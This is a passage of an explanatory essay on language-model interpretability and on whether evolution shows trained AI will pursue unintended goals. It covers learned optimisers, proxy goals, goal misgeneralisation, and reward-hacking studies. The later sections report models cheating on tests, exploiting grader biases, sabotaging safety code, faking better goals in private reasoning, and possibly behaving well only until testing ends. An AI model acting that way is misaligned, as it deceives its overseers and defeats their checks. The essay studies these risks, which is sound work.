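In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, writes a rhyming poem, it sometimes chooses the rhyme before writing the line. Because the model produces one word at a time, it could instead improvise until the end of each line and then look for a rhyme.

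The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features. These are components that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. They could then trace which features influenced others on the way to an answer. Because the second network only imitated the model, they checked the results by changing activations in the original.

When the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" had become active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and chose different earlier words to lead up to it. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 random poems. In 70 percent of cases, the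 model ended the next line with the added word.

Planning a rhyme can lower the next-token loss because poets choose the words in the middle of a line to lead up to its end. A model that has already worked out the likely rhyme can better predict the words before it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after the next-token stage, so the experiment doesn't show which stage produced the planning.

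Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests for this kind of planning, which would make it easier to compare models.

### A shared workspace for words

One influential theory of consciousness holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that people become aware of information when it enters a "global workspace" that all these processes can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with similar functions in Anthropic's Claude models.

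The Jacobian lens is a method for identifying the words a model is disposed to produce. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the probability of each word, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives one pattern of activation for each word. In the middle layers, about 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in activations.

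While a model completes the sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider", although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step produced the corresponding new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

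The same pattern can also serve several purposes. Researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the same replacement made the model answer three different questions with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, these swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best when the original word was already strongly active.

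Other processes don't depend on these patterns. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. Suppressing the most active patterns hardly affected simple classification but made multi-step reasoning much worse.

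The lens is designed to find representations that affect what a model says. The more informative finding is that the model also uses them in reasoning it never puts into words. To check whether they have a special role, the researchers split broader representations of an intermediate reasoning step into the part the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the captured part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder, even though the remainder was much larger.

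*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three assessments. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, emphasise that training did not explicitly promote a global workspace. They point to large differences from the brain, where activity circulates between regions and sustains itself. Patrick Butlin and colleagues say the case for a global workspace is not conclusive. Neel Nanda, the lead researcher on the modular addition work, reproduced the core findings in another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but doubts some of the finer details.

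Fairly strong evidence shows that some language models keep intermediate results in a form that many later calculations can use. A model trained only to predict the next token already had a version of this structure, so the later stages of training were not needed to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether such a model has experiences.

### Shortcuts and collections of heuristics

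Researchers have also found much cruder methods, sometimes in the same models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas, it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it also uses a shortcut.

The model adds 36 and 59 by combining heuristics. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation resembles what people write about addition, but it does not match the calculation inside the model.

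Shortcuts can fail when the usual patterns don't hold. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested language models, now very old, that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models often accepted that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", apparently because the sentences share so many words. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

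These results are consistent with the objective, since a shortcut lowers the loss wherever it works. Gradient descent creates no pressure to replace it unless another mechanism lowers the loss further or, with weight decay, does the same job with smaller parameters. More varied data helps because it includes cases where the shortcut fails. Evolution produces shortcuts too. For example, a chick will approach a stuffed polecat because the polecat has a head and neck.

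A collection of heuristics can also be complex and widely useful. The features that handle 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also help it complete academic references. If a journal began around 1960, the model can predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. To use its memorised addition table, it must first recognise from the context that it needs to add and which numbers to use.

Researchers can't easily tell how common each kind of mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they describe are ones where the method worked. Their imitation network leaves part of the model's activity unexplained, and their method doesn't explain why the model's attention layers move information where they do. The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. Researchers can therefore miss an orderly mechanism, or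 describe a messy one as more orderly than it is. Interventions are the best safeguard against these errors, but they test only the mechanism the researchers thought of.

### Mechanisms and goals

A complex mechanism doesn't have to involve a goal. The network that adds by rotation carries out an elaborate calculation to produce a score for each possible answer, but it doesn't choose between actions or steer towards a result.

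Planning comes closer to having a goal, because a plan leads to some outcome. In Sokoban, changing the agent's internal plan often made it take a longer route, but it still got the boxes onto the targets. Bush and colleagues identified the planned moves, but not what makes the agent prefer one plan to another. They also did not test what it would do if the training reward and some other outcome required different actions.

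A planned rhyme is an even more temporary aim, lasting only one line, and the model will write towards "green" as readily as towards "rabbit" if researchers change the relevant activations. To show that a system has a lasting goal, researchers would need evidence that it pursues the same outcome in many situations and adjusts its actions when its usual method is unavailable. They would also need to test it where that outcome no longer coincides with the reward, since two systems with different goals can behave identically throughout training.

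## Whether evolution shows that trained AI systems will have unintended goals

Engineers can't tell from a low loss what goal a system has, or whether it has one at all. Some writers on AI safety look to human evolution for guidance, because it is the only known case in which a search with a simple criterion produced minds as capable as ours. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection applied one criterion to our ancestors, reproductive success.
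2. The minds it built pursue other things, such as food, sex, status and the welfare of particular children.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. Trained AI systems will therefore probably pursue things other than their training objective.

Few people dispute that humans pursue goals other than reproduction. Most men, for example, have no interest in donating sperm. Critics have challenged the claims that selection had one criterion and that training resembles selection, and they question how much would follow if both were true.

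### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary used in this argument. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Plants are not optimisers either, because they follow responses that selection built into them, whereas people can also search among plans.

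A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained system that itself searches among options. Its objective is whatever it uses to compare them, which engineers don't write. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is a learned optimiser, because the definition concerns its internal workings. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied is a plausible example, because it forms and revises routes.

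Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour learned optimisers when a system has to deal with many different situations. In their simple model, the outer search has *P* bits of optimisation power, and each bit halves the set of candidates. Building a system that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f(x)* of this power. The outer search has to spread the rest over *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. The total applied to each situation is

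(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f(x)* is 10*x*. With 5 kinds of situation, a system that does no searching gets 1,000 / 5 = 200 bits for each kind, while one that can do 50 bits of searching gets 500 / 5 + 50 = 150. With 100 kinds, the first system gets 10 bits for each and the second gets 55. The model rests on questionable assumptions, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it is consistent with the usual explanation of why animals learn local facts for themselves.

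Other features of training could matter too:

| Feature of training | Expected effect on learned optimisers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for short descriptions | More likely | A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a long list of turns |
| A penalty for slow computation | Less likely | Searching takes time whenever the system runs |
| Memory from one step to the next | More likely | The system can save partial results and continue later |
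| Search that engineers build in | Less likely | The system has less reason to learn its own |
| Tasks that involve predicting people | More likely | A system that can work out other people's plans might reuse the same machinery to make its own |

Gradient descent also has to be able to reach such a system. If a search procedure is useless until most of its parts are in place, training may never assemble it, for the same reason that evolution can't build an eye without useful intermediate stages. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which learned optimisers arise were very poorly understood, and that AI systems at the time certainly did not include dangerous ones.

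### Why a learned goal might be a proxy

Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

More informative training data would not always help. Suppose a lamp comes on ten seconds after an agent presses a button, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that likes pressing the button presses it just as often as one that likes the light, so training based only on their actions can't favour either.

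Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons why training might favour proxies over the outer objective. First, pursuing a proxy takes less computation. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Second, there are many proxies, so some are probably simpler to represent than the outer objective. Third, a system gains nothing from knowing how proxies relate to the objective until it can affect them, so it may become competent at pursuing proxies first.

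A proxy goal can produce good behaviour for years. For example, a cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors will keep a house clean until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Penalising slow computation might make learned optimisers rarer, but it would also make those that did arise more likely to pursue proxy goals.

These reasons are about training, and most of them would hold even if humans had never evolved. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

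### From an illustration to a prediction

Later writers used the comparison to support stronger claims. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued that training hard on an exact loss function does not make a system represent that function and keep pursuing it in new conditions. He said this was what happened with humans, the only case we know about. The same year, his colleague Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the comparison with evolution the main argument of a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For".

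These works support conclusions of very different strength. The weak conclusion is that training a system on an objective does not guarantee that the system will adopt it as a goal. One strong conclusion is that the system's goals will be so alien that a world arranged to satisfy them would contain hardly anything people value. Another is that systems that behave well will suddenly stop doing so as their abilities grow.

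Human beings are a clear counterexample, and one is enough to establish the weak conclusion. The strong conclusions require evidence about how far and how fast goals diverge, and a single species is a small sample.

Defenders of the analogy say that even the weak conclusion is worrying, because an unchanged goal can produce behaviour nobody has seen before when new options become available. The drive to blink specifies the behaviour, but curiosity and compassion leave people to work out what to do. For most of history, people could do little about smallpox. Then, in very little time by evolutionary standards, people with the same motives built laboratories and international organisations and eradicated it.

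Critics answer that those people's ancestors would have understood the motive and might have approved of it. This is true, but it helps engineers only if they would endorse the original motive. If a system's goal is slightly wrong, new options can turn a harmless error into a serious one.

### Whether fitness was a target

Some critics deny that selection had a single criterion in the sense the argument requires. Suppose a breeder lets only the palest moths reproduce. Pale moths then have higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than paleness. Fitness measures how strongly the breeder selected for paleness.

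In nature, the favoured trait can change. Soot in nineteenth-century England made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see than pale ones, and the advantage reversed when the air became cleaner. In bacteria, the changes can form a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and takes over. The toxin is then useless, so strains that stop making it do better, and later so do strains that also stop making the antidote. Once no strain has the antidote, making the toxin is an advantage again.

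On this view, selection favoured people who cared for their children, felt jealous and enjoyed company, and people still do all three. A system trained on a fixed criterion should then keep to that criterion even more reliably.

The usual reply is that the criterion did stay fixed. Winning is still the criterion for a Go program after its opponents learn to counter an old tactic, and leaving more descendants was still the criterion for moths of either colour. Engineers also still have a problem if selection is described by the traits it favoured. An engineer writes down a score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to raise it, which may not be the behaviour the engineer had in mind.

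But this way of describing selection weakens the claim that the results are unpredictable. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says that our ancestors would have seemed to be maximising fitness well. The optimist answers that aliens watching them could have predicted that people with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about the frequency of genes. Both could be right, because an observer who studied people's appetites could have seen what was missed by one who only counted their children.

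Another objection is that evolution has no goals, so people can't have departed from them. But gradient descent has no goals either, and the argument needs only a criterion, which both processes have.

### Fresh learners in a new environment

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the claim that training resembles selection. In that comparison, the ancestral environment corresponds to training and the modern world to deployment. Pope replies that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. A modern person starts life with much the same genes as an ancestor and then learns from modern experience. Pope therefore considers ancestral and modern people separate training runs, and concludes that differences between them are no evidence about what one trained system does in new conditions.

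Pope thinks learning within a human life is a better comparison than evolution. Learning directly adjusts a very large number of connections in the brain, as training does in a network, and researchers can observe billions of people learning, whereas our species evolved only once.

His objection is strong against any attempt to use falling birth rates to estimate how far an AI system will stray. It has less force against the weak conclusion. The inherited circuits that make sugar rewarding have not changed, but they now reward people for eating things that harm them. Some people also first encountered the new conditions as adults. Many women in Matlab, for example, had grown up without modern contraceptives and used them when health workers brought them to the door.

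Human learning also has a gap between the outer signal and the learned goal, since people's values can outweigh the pleasure that helped form them. Those values usually resemble what people found rewarding as they grew up, so human learning is a more encouraging comparison than evolution. But neither comparison guarantees that a learner will adopt its training signal as its goal.

Pope's case against the sharp left turn is more convincing because he identifies why human abilities grew so fast. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once. In other animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

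Ordinary AI training has no such reserve of discarded learning. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer search, and let it run without supervision.

He accepts that progress could speed up in other ways, for instance if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects methods for controlling AI systems to keep working through most such advances. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent technical improvements, and expects none of the improvements to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods, though he recommends testing this. His main exception is methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure.

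Steven Byrnes takes a middle position in a 2025 review of the debate. He agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks the worry about sudden failure applies to future systems that can work out new ideas for themselves, as people do, because they would keep discovering options that their training never covered. In his view, the danger comes from this open-ended learning and does not depend on whether training resembles natural selection.

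### Breeders and trainers

Some readers of the 2025 book replied that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. No one chose the ancestral environment or intervened when people began to use contraception. AI developers choose the data and the rewards, and they can test a model and correct it. Selective breeding turned wolves into dogs, which have smaller adrenal glands and are far friendlier to people.

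Selective breeding can also produce traits that the breeder did not intend. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist mentions an experiment that selected insects for small populations. The insects evolved to eat one another's larvae rather than to breed less. When farmers bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got hens that bullied the others, because a hen can lay more eggs than its neighbours by stopping them from laying.

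The hens also show that a breeder can respond by changing the selection criterion. In the 1990s, after seeing what the old criterion produced, William Muir selected whole cages by their combined output, and got hens that lived together more peacefully and laid more eggs. Developers can change their criterion too, as long as they notice the problem and the system hasn't become too powerful to correct.

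The optimist in the dialogue adds that evolution gave very sparse feedback. It selected only on how many descendants an animal left, so many strange sets of drives could do well. A language model trains on billions of examples of the right output, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. This is a good reply for the stage of training when a model learns to predict text. But later stages often use a single score for a long piece of work, such as whether a program passes its tests, which is much closer to the feedback that evolution gave.

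The comparison with breeding has another limit. A language model may have been trained on a good deal of text about how developers test language models, and it could use that information to behave well only until the testing ends. A dog that bites strangers can't hide the habit until the breeder has chosen the next generation, because it doesn't know what the breeder is looking for.

### A concept our ancestors lacked

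Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, and they could not have learned about genes from anything they saw or heard. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a brain built to want fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA and what affects its spread. A desire for food is much simpler to specify because it refers to things an animal can see, smell and taste.

Lande's equation describes the same obstacle. If nobody in a population wants to spread their genes as such, that desire has no variance, so selection can't make it more common, however useful it would be. Even if a few people had formed the concept of spreading their genes, the genome would have had to attach a motive to that concept without being able to specify where in the brain it was. The fact that people don't want fitness is therefore weak evidence about minds that can understand their outer objective during training.

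Language models read about loss functions, reward models and tests, and can explain what their developers want from them. During training, a model may already have internal representations of honesty, its developers' wishes and the program that grades its answers, and gradient descent can adjust how each representation affects its behaviour.

This removes one reason for expecting a wide gap between an AI system's goal and its outer objective. Developers can try to make the idea of honesty motivate a model, which evolution could not do with the idea of fitness. This may fail, because a model can represent a value without acting on it. To write a convincing murderer, a model must understand the murderer's motives, and it can describe an honest person's motives equally well without acting on them.

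Closing the gap between a system's goal and the outer objective could also be dangerous. The outer objective is a score, which developers use because high scores usually go with the behavior they want. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish giving a system the outer objective as its goal (inner alignment) from choosing an objective that matches the designers' intentions (outer alignment). A system whose only goal is a high score is fully inner aligned, but it will cheat whenever cheating scores higher.

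In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris analyse this by asking which motives training would strengthen. They treat an AI system as a collection of patterns of thought, each of which gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training rewards. A model that writes programs might have any of these motives:

| Motive | When only a working program passes the tests | When a false solution can also pass |
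|---|---|---|
| To write working programs | High score | Lower score on hard problems |
| To get a high score | High score | High score |
| To get through training and pursue some other aim later | High score | High score |

If only working programs pass, all three motives score equally well, and the outcome depends on which was more likely to form. If false solutions pass, training favours the other two motives over an honest wish to write good programs. A mixture of many narrower drives could score as well as any of the three, and it is the closest counterpart to human motives.

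There is some evidence that a model can develop goals about the system that grades it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model documents describing 52 supposed biases of the systems that score language models, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The researchers set out to create this goal, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce it. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the test's scorer worked.

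The comparison with evolution could lead people to overlook the possibility that a trained AI system's goal will be to get a high score. A person who wanted above all to pass on their genes would be extremely unusual, but an AI system with the equivalent goal may not be.

### Agents that kept to the wrong goal

In 2026 some critics argued that broad analogies are no longer useful. Someone estimating the casualties of a possible war between two countries would study the two armies if they could, rather than rely on the average for all past wars. Similarly, the critics say, experiments on AI systems should now outweigh anything we can infer from human evolution. Defenders answer that evolution was always just an example of a more general point, that a good score doesn't show how a system achieves it. Both sides can therefore accept experiments as the better test.

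Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it ran through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. They trained another agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese.

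Rohin Shah and colleagues published further examples the same year. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that did so. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected penalties, even though it could have detected that its reward was falling.

These experiments confirm the weak conclusion without relying on evidence from evolution. Critics think the results are less mysterious than they sound, because training had rewarded the second agent for going to the upper right corner and it kept doing so. Anyone who looked at the training mazes could have predicted the error, and varying the position of the cheese would be an obvious remedy. But such remedies require somebody to anticipate how later conditions will differ from training. The agents were small, and their behaviour doesn't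 show that they searched among plans, so they may not have been learned optimisers.

### Reward hacking that spread

More recent experiments study reward hacking in language models. Reward hacking is getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The evolution argument is about goals that differ from the outer objective, but a model that hacks does very well by that objective, so researchers wanted to know what else the model learns when training rewards it for cheating.

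MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to have better goals than it did.

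Several changes to training reduced the problem:

- Stopping the model from cheating in the first place prevented the spread.
- Ordinary safety training, in which people or models rate answers, made it behave well in conversations like those it trained on, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. More varied safety training helped.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the other misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated almost every time it could.

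The last method, inoculation prompting, is the most informative about how goals form. The model cheated and was rewarded for it with or without the instruction, but the instruction greatly changed how it learned to behave elsewhere. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions comes to act like a dishonest person in general, because dishonest acts go together in the text it learned from. If so, the outer objective only partly determines a model's goals, and engineers can influence the rest by changing the context in which the model learns, a method natural selection did not have.

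The misconduct also resembled what people do when they lie about their aims or sabotage a colleague's work, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing could have learned it there. This counts somewhat against the prediction that AI systems will have alien goals, at least for systems that first learn from human text. But it gives little reason to think those goals would be less dangerous.

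The result does not depend on one company's training, but the size of the effect seems to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same effect outside a company's production training and found low rates of misconduct on every test except one, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. Models told to cheat had the highest average rate. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding, but the rates are so low and the margins of error so wide that it is hard to conclude much from it.

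*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) agrees better with the original. Misconduct rose when models began to cheat and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with an instruction that presented cheating as acceptable scored about as well as models that had never cheated.

In the same study, researchers tried to get this benefit by changing the model's beliefs. Before the programming tasks, they trained it on invented documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model then stated this belief when asked, defended it in debate and under hostile questioning, and described its own cheating more favourably. But the belief did not protect it the way the instruction did, and misconduct still spread once it learned to cheat. What a model says about cheating, even when it sounds sincere, can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from being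 rewarded for cheating.
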